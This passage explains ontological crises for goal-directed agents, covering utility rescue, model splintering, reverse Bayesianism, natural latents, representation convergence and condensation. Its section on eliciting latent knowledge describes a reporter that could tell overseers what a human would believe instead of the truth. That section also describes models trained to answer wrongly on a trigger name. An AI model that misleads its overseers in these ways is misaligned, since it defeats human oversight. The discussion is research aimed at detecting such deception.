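Adding the correct physics to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose the agent gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9 per cent, but its utility function gives the same value to every world with nuclear physics because none contains indivisible carbon. The agent would then choose its actions based only on their consequences in worlds without nuclear physics, which it gives a total probability of 0.1 per cent.

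The natural repair is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, but such nuclei can have different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-12 has six, carbon-13 has seven and makes up about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon, and carbon-14 has eight and is radioactive, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. The old utility function doesn't determine which of these count, because its ontology didn't distinguish them.

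The choice of which isotopes count affects what the agent does. If only carbon-12 counts, each carbon-13 atom also disqualifies its neighbours, because they don't have four carbon-12 atoms around them. About 5.4 per cent of the atoms in a natural diamond would fail the test, and the agent might take existing diamonds apart to purify them. If carbon-14 counts fully, the agent may build diamonds from carbon that slowly decays into nitrogen.

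*Ontology identification* compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who has only thought about whole human minds may learn that minds have parts and chimpanzees have some of them. Knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain would not settle whether it should count as a person. The article therefore suggests separating the formal task of carrying the goal over to clear cases, such as carbon-12, from deciding what to do about unclear ones. The agent could ask its programmers about the unclear cases, but only if it can still identify its programmers. If its definition of a programmer also refers to indivisible atoms, it faces the same problem.

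The agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered a new theory of matter, and its goal would have to carry over to that representation too.

### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a default rule in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. If something a person values turns out to consist of something else, they should value what it consists of in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends that they conclude that warm water contains moving particles and is as warm as ever, rather than mourn the discovery that heat does not exist.

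The rule preserves people's judgements about familiar situations, so anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter still does. It can be applied only once someone has worked out what the valued thing consists of, which the diamond maximiser could not do. It is also unclear how to apply the rule when one concept splits into two. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single thing, they could keep valuing both, or decide that the two had never belonged together.

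Yudkowsky asks people who are still undecided whether they would rather become someone who stopped caring about warmth or someone who valued particles in motion. Either person would be consistent, so he doesn't claim that logic requires the rule.

Some values include a mistaken theory. If people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good, the real thing closest to caloric might be electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that they go back to the feelings they had before adopting the theory and attach those to moving particles. But many of the principles people value most also have mistaken beliefs in their history. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology contributed to opposition to slavery, and leaves open how far back a person should go.

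### Keeping several interpretations

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that occurred together in one model no longer do so in another, making a concept or reward defined by them ambiguous. He proposes concept extrapolation, which involves finding several ways to extend the concept that all agree on the old cases, then acting cautiously or asking for guidance where they disagree.

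The diamond maximiser could consider three definitions of carbon: all isotopes, only the stable ones, or only carbon-12. Pure carbon-12 diamond counts as diamond under all three, so a cautious agent could make that and set aside the remaining 1.1 per cent of its carbon until someone settled the question.

This method preserves agreement on the clear cases without assuming that they settle the rest. It requires that the right extension be among those the agent considers, which is much like realizability, and that some available action be acceptable under all of them. The second requirement fails in de Blanc's corridor, where the old second cell could correspond to either of two new cells and the agent can't stand in both at once. The method also fails for ghosts, since no extension of the concept applies to anything real.

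### Translating what an AI knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could replace the diamond without the change showing on camera. The AI's model might represent the theft even though the predicted video looks normal. ARC wanted to train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state.

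People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On these cases, a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms would do as well as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ when the video is deceptive, which is when people most need the answer. Training could favour simpler reporters, but ARC pointed out that imitating a person might be simpler than translating from an unfamiliar ontology.

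A successful translator would let people use the AI's superior predictions without adopting its model. It would have to preserve the truth of answers to human questions. This assumes that the AI's model contains something that determines the answers, which it might not for questions about a ghost or about whether carbon-14 is really carbon.

ARC later turned to the easier task of detecting when the AI predicts a normal-looking video for an unusual reason. If the prediction usually depends on the diamond staying in place but this time depends on someone tampering with the camera, a warning would be enough, even without a translation. But the method requires a precise account of when two predictions have the same explanation, and a new but harmless explanation could also trigger the warning.

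Experiments on language models have had some success with simpler versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could often still recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity. However, the researchers already knew those answers and could state them in human terms, so the result doesn't show that the approach would work across a large difference in ontology.

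### Values that apply to every hypothesis

Kosoy has suggested avoiding translation by stating the goal in a loose model that never changes. This model is a partial hypothesis that contains the things the person values but leaves open much of how they behave. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map into the loose model, and so inherits its goal. For example, an atomic theory and a nuclear theory could each come with a map to "amount of diamond".

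The agent could then change its physics as often as necessary without losing its goal. But someone has to choose a loose model that the real world fits, and the maps settle the unclear cases in advance. A nuclear hypothesis that counts carbon-14 and one that doesn't can predict the same observations, so the agent could not use evidence to choose between them. Kosoy leaves open what guarantees are possible in such cases.

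In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Appel, value depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if the universe's physical state depends on the computation's result. A mind would therefore have the same value whether it turned out to consist of atoms or of quantum fields.

This works only for values that can be expressed in terms of computations. Happiness might qualify if it is a kind of computation, but the diamond maximiser values diamonds for their material. In its original form, the theory also requires that running an extra computation never makes things worse, so an agent that follows it can't simply prefer that a computation amounting to suffering not take place. Kosoy herself has expressed doubt about applying the theory to humans.

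### Old probabilities and new possibilities

Beliefs need separate treatment, because an agent can know exactly how much it values each possibility and still not know how to make room for a new one. Bayes' rule adjusts probabilities within a fixed set of possibilities. Two economists, Karni and Vierø, proposed a rule in 2013 for when the set itself grows, and called it reverse Bayesianism. For any two incompatible old possibilities $A$ and $B$ with positive probability,

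$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability before the change and $P^+$ is its probability after.

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7, and then realises that it might hail. If hail gets 0.1, the other two share the remaining 0.9 in the same ratio as before, so rain gets 0.27 and dry weather 0.63. The agent would accept the same odds as before on rain against dry weather in a bet that is cancelled if it hails. Keeping the ratio fixed doesn't determine the 0.1 given to hail. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point this out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* and add further assumptions to narrow the choice.

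Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept the rule in the restricted settings its defenders describe but reject it as a general requirement. A new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. When physicists first considered special relativity, they had reason to change their relative confidence in two older ideas: that the measured speed of light is the same for every observer, and that it varies with the observer's motion.

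The rule can also fail when an agent only divides the old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, someone thinks a cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the film's language could be easy or difficult. She expects the owner to choose easy films and associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she first gave a thriller a probability of 0.5, and now gives easy language a probability of 0.8. If she thinks a thriller has a probability of 0.7 when the language is easy and 0.4 when it is difficult, her overall probability for a thriller rises to 0.64.

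Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that have the same form but need opposite answers. In the first, a guest hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer must be either the landlord or his tenant Bob. She then realises there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then learns some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table uses an assumed probability of 0.2 for the new possibility in both cases.

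| Case | Before | Sensible probabilities after | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads to tails |

Keeping both ratios in either case would leave no probability for the new possibility. For example, the guest originally gave "a tenant" and "Bob" the same probability, so keeping them equal would give the other tenant a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested applying the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. Mahtani shows that their definition of irrelevance gives the right answer for the shower but not for the coin. In the coin case, heads and the lion would have to stay equal, at 0.4 each, which would give a fair coin a 0.6 probability of landing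 tails.

The weather example has the same ambiguity. If the agent's 0.3 was its probability of any precipitation, and rain was the only kind it had thought of, then the probability of hail should come out of that 0.3. The probability of rain would drop to 0.2, and dry weather would stay at 0.7. The original numbers don't show which answer is right.

### Replies to the counterexamples

One defence is that the old propositions change meaning when the agent thinks of something new, so the rule never compares the same propositions before and after. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the rule then survives but loses most of its interest. It can't help an agent decide how confident to be that it will rain, because it concerns a proposition the agent no longer holds.

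Another defence divides the change into two steps. The agent first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that alters them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formalises this idea, with reverse Bayesianism as the special case where the second step changes nothing. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, generalise the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the agent had thought possible. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts a second step in their own examples, since the person at the cinema learns nothing further after thinking about language.

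De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesianism needs no special rule for expanding the set of possibilities. An agent can always include a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of", and every discovery then splits an existing possibility. The weather agent might have started with 0.27 for rain, 0.63 for dry weather and 0.1 for anything else. If it later gives hail 0.06, it keeps 0.04 for further surprises. Critics usually object that the agent has no principled way to choose a probability for the catch-all, but de Canson denies that this makes catch-all propositions defective.

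Even with a suitable probability, a catch-all hypothesis is hard for an embedded agent to use. To update it by Bayes' rule, the agent has to know how likely each observation would be if something it hadn't thought of were true. A partial hypothesis that allows anything would better reflect the agent's ignorance, but it would also be less informative.

Mahtani explains this by saying that people already have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on her first visit to a large shared house would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their reactions must differ because of something else in their minds. If Mahtani is right, an abstraction that records only the agent's explicit probabilities leaves out information needed when the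 agent's ontology changes.

None of these rules determines how much the agent should value the new possibility. A farmer who rates rain at 1 and dry weather at 0 can add hail as a possibility and keep her beliefs consistent, but her old utilities don't imply that hail would ruin the crop.

### Does a correct translation always exist?

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai asks whether some ontological crises have no solution. People's everyday model of the world treats the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and pain as a property of a person, whereas physics describes only particles and fields. People now plan with the everyday model and consult physics only for particular questions. Dai doubts that they can keep doing this if they become able to copy themselves many times or merge their minds.

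A translation would then be necessary, and Dai suggests there may be no acceptable one. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled method. But evolution assembled their models piecemeal, and perhaps no principled method works for those models. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions. Both could be right, since there may be many possible translations and no good reason to choose any of them.

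Writers on the subject often cite a believer's loss of faith as an ontological crisis. Dai doubts that it is a severe one, if it is one at all, because a world without gods still contains the believer, other people and ordinary objects. Another commenter thought the loss could matter more if avoiding God's displeasure had always taken priority over the believer's other preferences. Those preferences might never have affected a choice, so the believer would not have had to work out what they were. Without God, the believer would have to base every choice on them.

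Arbital lists three responses for someone who had defined goodness as whatever God wants. The person could despair, find the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that existed before the theory and apply them to the world as it is. Yudkowsky finds the last most appealing. It drops the theory without dropping everything the theory was supposed to explain, such as concern for other people.

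Some values concern things that have no close counterpart in the new ontology. Someone who wanted only for ghosts to be happy could reasonably drop the goal on learning that there are none. But if they still give ghosts a one-in-a-million chance of existing and care about nothing else, that chance will determine every choice, just as the remaining 0.1 per cent did for the diamond maximiser.

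## Natural latents and guaranteed translation

De Blanc's method starts after an agent has changed its ontology, when its old variables may have no counterpart in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask whether an agent can choose its variables beforehand so that a translation is certain to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

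Alice can also be an agent before an ontological crisis, and Bob the same agent after it. The function then maps the new variable to the old one, the same direction as de Blanc's map $\phi$. If Alice's utility depends on her variable, and her variable is a function of Bob's, then each of Bob's states has a definite utility, and the agent doesn't need to average over several old states.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, so agreement about predictions doesn't guarantee that one theory's concepts can be translated into the other's. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that people do share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings before they hear the word.

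### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are usually parts of the world separated in space or time. A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once its value is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. In the approximate version, the error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the mutual information between the observables given $\Lambda$.

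A latent variable satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, so that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it if any one patch reveals the colour. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ given either observable, $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$.

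Either condition is easy to meet alone. All of $X_1$ always mediates, because once Alice knows $X_1$, she can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. A constant is redundant because she knows its value without observing anything. A natural latent must meet both conditions, so it has to account for all the dependence between the observables and contain nothing that can be learned from only one of them. Temperature is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. Each region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the motions of the particles in the two regions are nearly independent.

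### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Let $M$ be any variable that mediates between the observables, and let $R$ be any variable that is redundant over them. Alice can calculate $R$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two results always agree.

If she learns the value of $M$, the observables become independent, and so do the two calculations. Two independent results are certain to agree only if just one result is possible. If $R$ could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for instance, the calculations would disagree half the time. Each value of $M$ therefore allows only one value of $R$, so $R$ is a function of $M$.

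When the conditions hold only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell prove that

$$H(R \mid M) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

so small errors in the conditions leave only a little uncertainty about $R$.

### The two halves of the translation theorem

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between those observables. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

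If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so it can be calculated from the observables in two ways. Bob agrees with her about the observables, so the two calculations also always match in his model. His own latent variable mediates between the observables, so it determines hers.

The converse relies on the guarantee covering every latent variable Bob might use. He might use $X_1$ itself, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_1$. He might instead use $X_2$, so it must also be a function of $X_2$. Together, these two requirements are redundancy. Since Alice's variable is already assumed to mediate, it is natural. Without that assumption, a constant would satisfy the guarantee, because it is a function of anything Bob could use, even though it carries no information.

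Bob uses an observable as his latent variable, as someone would who believes that the first event directly causes the second. If Alice knew that Bob preferred some kinds of explanation, a weaker condition than naturalness might be enough for her. The theorem covers the case where she knows only that his latent variable mediates, much as an agent knows little about the theory that will replace its own.

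The guarantee runs in only one direction, because Bob's variable may contain details that Alice can't recover from hers. If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so their values match one to one.

### A shared bit, a noisy copy and a biased coin

Suppose two records share a fair bit $S$, and each also contains its own independent, fair private bit. $S$ is an exact natural latent because it can be read from either record and the records are independent given $S$. If Alice uses $S$ as her latent variable, she can work it out from Bob's, whether he uses $S$, one whole record, or both records. The records would also be independent given the whole first record, but if Alice used that as her latent variable and Bob used only $S$, she could not work out the first record's private bit from his.

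Now suppose that each record is a single fair bit and that the two agree 90 per cent of the time. Every combination of values is possible, so a variable that each bit alone determines exactly must be a constant. A constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree, so there is no exact natural latent. The table shows, in bits, how far three candidates are from being one.

| Candidate | Shared information left unexplained | Uncertainty given the first bit | Uncertainty given the second bit |
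|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A hidden bit that each record copies with a 5.3% error rate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If Alice uses the first bit and Bob uses the second, they make the same predictions and both variables mediate, but neither can translate the other's variable exactly. The two coins that illustrated the pointers problem match in only 75 per cent of throws, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation between the woman's magnet and her assistant's causal link.

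Wentworth and Lorell work through a case where the conditions nearly hold. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, initially thinking every bias equally likely. She records which face came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, so it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her record. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her record.

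This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own majority without error, so only the second batch contributes, and the bound falls to 0.058. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

These figures are averages over all the biases the coin might have. Knowing the bias makes the majority almost certain if the bias is far from one half, but leaves nearly a full bit of uncertainty about the majority if it is very close to one half. An approximate translation can therefore have a small average error and still be useless in a few situations, which is a problem if the agent's goal concerns those situations.

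### Equal predictions in an ontological crisis

Wentworth and Lorell say that Alice and Bob need to agree only about the chosen observables and may disagree about everything else. This is their reply to the objection that assuming equal predictions excludes the cases where a translation is needed, since an agent usually adopts a new theory because it predicts something differently.

De Blanc's temperature agent shows how this could help. Suppose the observables are the readings from two large sets of thermometers, one at each end of a room. Classical and quantum physics predict nearly the same readings in an ordinary room, although they disagree about matter close to absolute zero. Temperature, rounded to a tenth of a degree, is approximately a natural latent over the two sets. The agent could therefore expect the temperature of ordinary rooms to have a counterpart in the quantum model, but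 the theorem would not guarantee one for very cold rooms. Both ontologies must also be able to describe the observables. If the agent had chosen the positions of atoms in each half of the room as its observables, the crisis would have removed those as well.

However, the theorem assumes that the predictions about the observables are identical, not just "nearly the same". Its error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences in those predictions. Two theories of physics will often give very slightly different probabilities even where both work well.

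The agent also has to choose its variables before it has seen the new theory. Wentworth and Lorell say that a scientist can expect a natural latent to carry forward if the old theory correctly predicted the two parts of the world it relates, because any later theory that also predicts them correctly will agree with the old one about them. This condition is a form of realizability, but it covers only two observables, not the whole world. An embedded agent is much more likely to meet it, because it can store a good model of a few observables, such as thermometer readings.

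### Dividing the world, and explaining the division

Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe in the same way. In the shared-bit example, the two records contain four bits. Suppose Bob instead puts both copies of $S$ into one observable and both private bits into the other. His observables are then independent, so a constant mediates between them, and he needs no latent variable corresponding to $S$.

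The accuracy of the translation also depends on how the agents divide their observations. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant if each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable. If the agents instead treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, both give nearly the same estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend combining many small observations into a few large ones.

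The theorem also requires Bob's latent variable to explain everything that links the observables. If his model is only a table of how often each pair of records occurs, it has no such variable. Alice could still treat one of the records as his latent variable, but then she would get her answer from the record and learn nothing about his concepts.

If Bob's variable does mediate, Alice can find the translation by using his model to generate an example of $X_1$ from a value of his variable, then applying her own function $f_1$ to the result. If Bob's model is a neural network, she must first find out which part of its internal state acts as the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

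The translation preserves how a latent variable relates to the observables, even if an agent is mistaken about that relation. Suppose the faulty water gauge from earlier is attached to a sealed tank, and the observables are its morning and evening readings. Alice trusts the gauge, while Bob knows that it reads two litres too high. Each uses the amount of water as a latent variable. Both variables are natural over the two readings, and Alice's 50 litres corresponds to Bob's 48. If Alice's goal is to have 50 litres in the tank, it translates into a goal of 48 litres for Bob. The translation carries over her mistake about the gauge, so the tank would hold two litres less than she wanted.

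A goal can also refer to something that the chosen observables don't reveal. In ARC's vault example, the video doesn't determine whether the diamond is still there. If the same is true of all the available observables, no natural latent corresponds to the goal.

### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if the same fact can be read from either observable and the observables are independent given that fact. Wentworth and Lorell say that in practice the interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Nobody can read the temperature of a gas from one particle, but a region with billions of particles gives a very precise estimate.

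Natural latents also arise in systems that change on two very different timescales. Suppose a particle bounces around in one of two equal chambers joined by a tiny hole. Within a few seconds, its position no longer depends on where in the chamber it started, but its chance of changing chambers in any second is only one in 10,000. After 100 seconds, its starting and current positions are nearly independent once the starting chamber is known. There is about a 99 per cent chance that the particle is in its starting chamber, so its current position leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which chamber it started in.

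After 10,000 seconds this uncertainty has grown to 0.99 bits, nearly that of a fair coin flip. The starting chamber is then no longer close to a natural latent, although it still mediates. After half a second it is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the particle is still close to where it began. Whether "which chamber" is a natural concept depends on how far ahead the agents need to look.

### Evidence from trained networks

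Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of mind will come to use natural latents, and they give two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with little memory might store it to predict one observable from another. It also contains everything redundant over the observables, so a system that must cope with losing one input might track it. They don't prove that this convergence happens.

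As evidence that it does, they cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally from that input. The researchers gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' Wikipedia captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's representations and counted how many were the same. More capable language models agreed more closely with the vision models, even though nobody had trained the two kinds of model together. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports convergence, reporting that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions of meaning in ways that match human judgements.

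In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) disputed how much the networks share. They showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this in 204 pairs of vision and language models, they randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between the language models' capability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

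*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two questions: whether the comparison is local or global, and whether it concerns relationships or distances. The paper also compares the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each representation. After the same correction, agreement about these links rose with capability too, so some of the shared structure is global. Agreement about distances was much weaker. When a 1 per cent mismatch in distance cut the credit for a shared neighbour to 37 per cent, the scores fell to less than 6 per cent of their original level.

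A more serious challenge is that vision and language models agree less as the collection of pictures grows. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still agreed well. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there are few cars to choose from. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between the two kinds of model held up only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but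 organise the details within them differently.

They also tested 55 language models and found that, when they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newest models no longer followed the original upward trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a broad knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. The language and vision models shared just over 30 per cent of their neighbours, compared with about 50 per cent for models of the same kind. But these comparisons again used ten neighbours among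 1,024 items, so they don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) presents evidence that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. It argues that we should not expect the two to converge, because pictures and text contain different information. A more complex map might still work.

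The theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect this mixture of agreement and disagreement. If the picture and the caption are the two observables, "a car" is close to redundant, because either one reveals it. The pose appears only in the picture and the make may appear only in the caption, like the private bits in the two records, so neither has to be translatable. But none of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy. The theorem guarantees a function between variables and doesn't require them to place the same items close together, so scores for neighbours or distances, whether low or high, neither refute nor confirm it. The networks may also agree because they learned from overlapping data on the internet.

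*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that networks represent the same reality. The networks could have picked up the same spurious correlation.

### Three kinds of ontological foundation

People naturally think of a water bottle as a thing, but they don't think of its left half as one. Wentworth calls an explanation of such preferences an ontological foundation, and in *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* he sorts the explanations he knows of into three kinds.

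Translatability explains why an agent has a concept by its need to share the concept with other agents, or to keep using it as its own model changes. The theorem about natural latents concerns this kind of explanation.

Environment structure explains a concept by how the world behaves. In a gas, tiny errors in measuring the particles grow so quickly that soon only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, are useful for prediction. Any agent that wants to predict the gas will need those summaries, even if it never talks to another agent. Wentworth's "Telephone Theorem" generalises this. Roughly, when information passes through a long series of steps, whatever is not almost perfectly preserved at nearly every step is eventually lost.

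A foundation in mind structure explains a concept by how learning systems work. A network has many possible settings that perform equally well on its task. Wentworth suggests that the great majority of these settings may use much the same internal interfaces, so different training methods would tend to find the same interfaces. He stresses that this might not be true. Ideally, researchers would develop all three kinds of foundation and show that they lead to the same concepts.

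Commenters on the post found gaps in each. An agent may have a translatable world model but no reason to divide it into separate concepts. One commenter suggested that separate concepts let an agent retrieve only the information each situation calls for. The same commenter wanted an account of environment structure to explain what makes something the same object over time, or two objects instances of one kind. They were least hopeful about mind structure, because people regroup their concepts to suit the context, while the interfaces in a network may be fixed.

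Another commenter proposed understandability as a fourth foundation. Two programs can behave identically even though one is a tangle of long, repetitive functions and the other is clearly organised. A programmer could translate either into their own terms, but the tangled one would take far longer. Even if a translation is guaranteed to exist, producing it could take more time and memory than an embedded agent has.

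## Condensation and concepts organised by the questions they answer

An agent rarely needs everything it knows at once. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) describes how to divide knowledge into parts so that an agent can answer any set of questions by retrieving as little as possible. Like the theory of natural latents, it gives conditions under which two agents' concepts translate into each other. But condensation covers a system of latent variables, from general to specific, whereas a natural latent is a single variable.

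### Notebooks at an information desk

Demski explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors may ask any of a fixed list of questions, sometimes several at once. The clerk's notebooks contain the answers, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Once a visitor has finished asking, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only thing to minimise is the amount of text the clerk fetches.

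Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If a separate notebook on differential equations is tagged with both subjects, a visitor who asks about both gets that material only once. A single notebook on everything would avoid the repetition too, but the clerk would also have to fetch the fluid mechanics for someone who only asked about fish populations.

Ordinary data compression minimises the total length of the text regardless of how people will use it, so a reader often has to unpack a whole file to find one fact.

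### Givens, latents and scores

In Eisenstat's probabilistic version, the questions become given variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with a known joint distribution. Each set $A$ of givens has a latent variable $Y_A$, which contributes to exactly the givens in $A$, like a notebook with those tags. Many of these latents may be constants, which take no bits to encode. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine its value.

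To answer a set of questions $Q$, the agent retrieves every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The simple score adds up their entropies:

$$\sum_{A \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A)$$

This can count the same information twice. Whenever the agent retrieves a specific latent, it also retrieves the more general ones above it, which contribute to all the same givens and more. The specific latent therefore doesn't need to repeat what they contain. The conditioned score allows for this:

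$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{A \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A \mid Y_B \text{ for all } B \supsetneq A)$$

Neither score can be lower than $H(X_Q)$, the entropy of the answers, because the agent can work out the answers from what it retrieves. A condensation is perfect if the conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions, and simply perfect if the simple score does too.

The two records share one fair random bit, and each also has a private bit. They show the difference between good and bad filing. The table gives the conditioned score in bits.

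| How the agent files the bits | First record | Second record | Both records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit once, each private bit separately | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Everything in one file | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each complete record in its own file | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First record as the shared file, second private bit separately | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. If the agent kept a shared file for the common bit and also repeated that bit in each private file, the simple score would rise to 3 for one record and 5 for both, but the conditioned score would stay at 2 and 3.

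### The two ways to waste retrieval

Let $Y_Q$ stand for all the latents the agent retrieves for the questions $Q$. The gap between the conditioned score and its minimum has two parts:

$$\chi(Q) - H(X_Q) = D_Q + H(Y_Q \mid X_Q)$$

$D_Q$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the retrieved latents and one in which each latent depends directly only on those above it. It measures information that the agent retrieves more than once. The other term measures information that the agent retrieves but the answers don't determine. In the table, when someone asks about both records, the agent retrieves one bit twice from the two complete files. When someone asks about only one record, the agent retrieves one bit from the single file that the answer doesn't determine.

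Neither part can be negative, so a condensation is perfect only if both are zero for every set of questions. Eisenstat proves that this happens exactly when each given determines every latent that contributes to it and the latents form a Bayesian network in which the parents of each latent are the more general latents above it.

The first condition is very strict because a single example has to reveal everything general about it. One flip of a coin doesn't reveal the coin's bias, so a condensation that uses the bias as the latent above individual flips isn't perfect. As with natural latents, grouping the flips into large batches helps.

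### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Alice and Bob both make perfect condensations of the two records and put the shared bit $S$ at the top. Alice puts the first record's private bit in that record's own file, while Bob puts whether that bit equals $S$. Neither file alone gives any information about the other, but anyone who also has $S$ can convert either file into the other.

Eisenstat's theorem therefore compares bundles of latents. The bundle for a set of givens $A$ consists of $Y_A$ and every latent above it. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same givens, each agent's bundle for $A$ is a function of the other's, though the individual latents at $A$ don't have to match.

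With two givens, this follows from the rule that a mediator determines anything redundant. Either given determines Alice's top latent, because her condensation is perfect, and the givens are independent conditional on Bob's top latent, so his top latent determines hers. By the same argument, hers determines his. The bundle for a single given contains all the latents that contribute to it. In a perfect condensation, this bundle carries the same information as the given, so the agents' bundles for each given also match.

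The result is enough to carry over a goal. If Alice's utility depends on the private bit, Bob can calculate it from his two files together, but not from either one alone.

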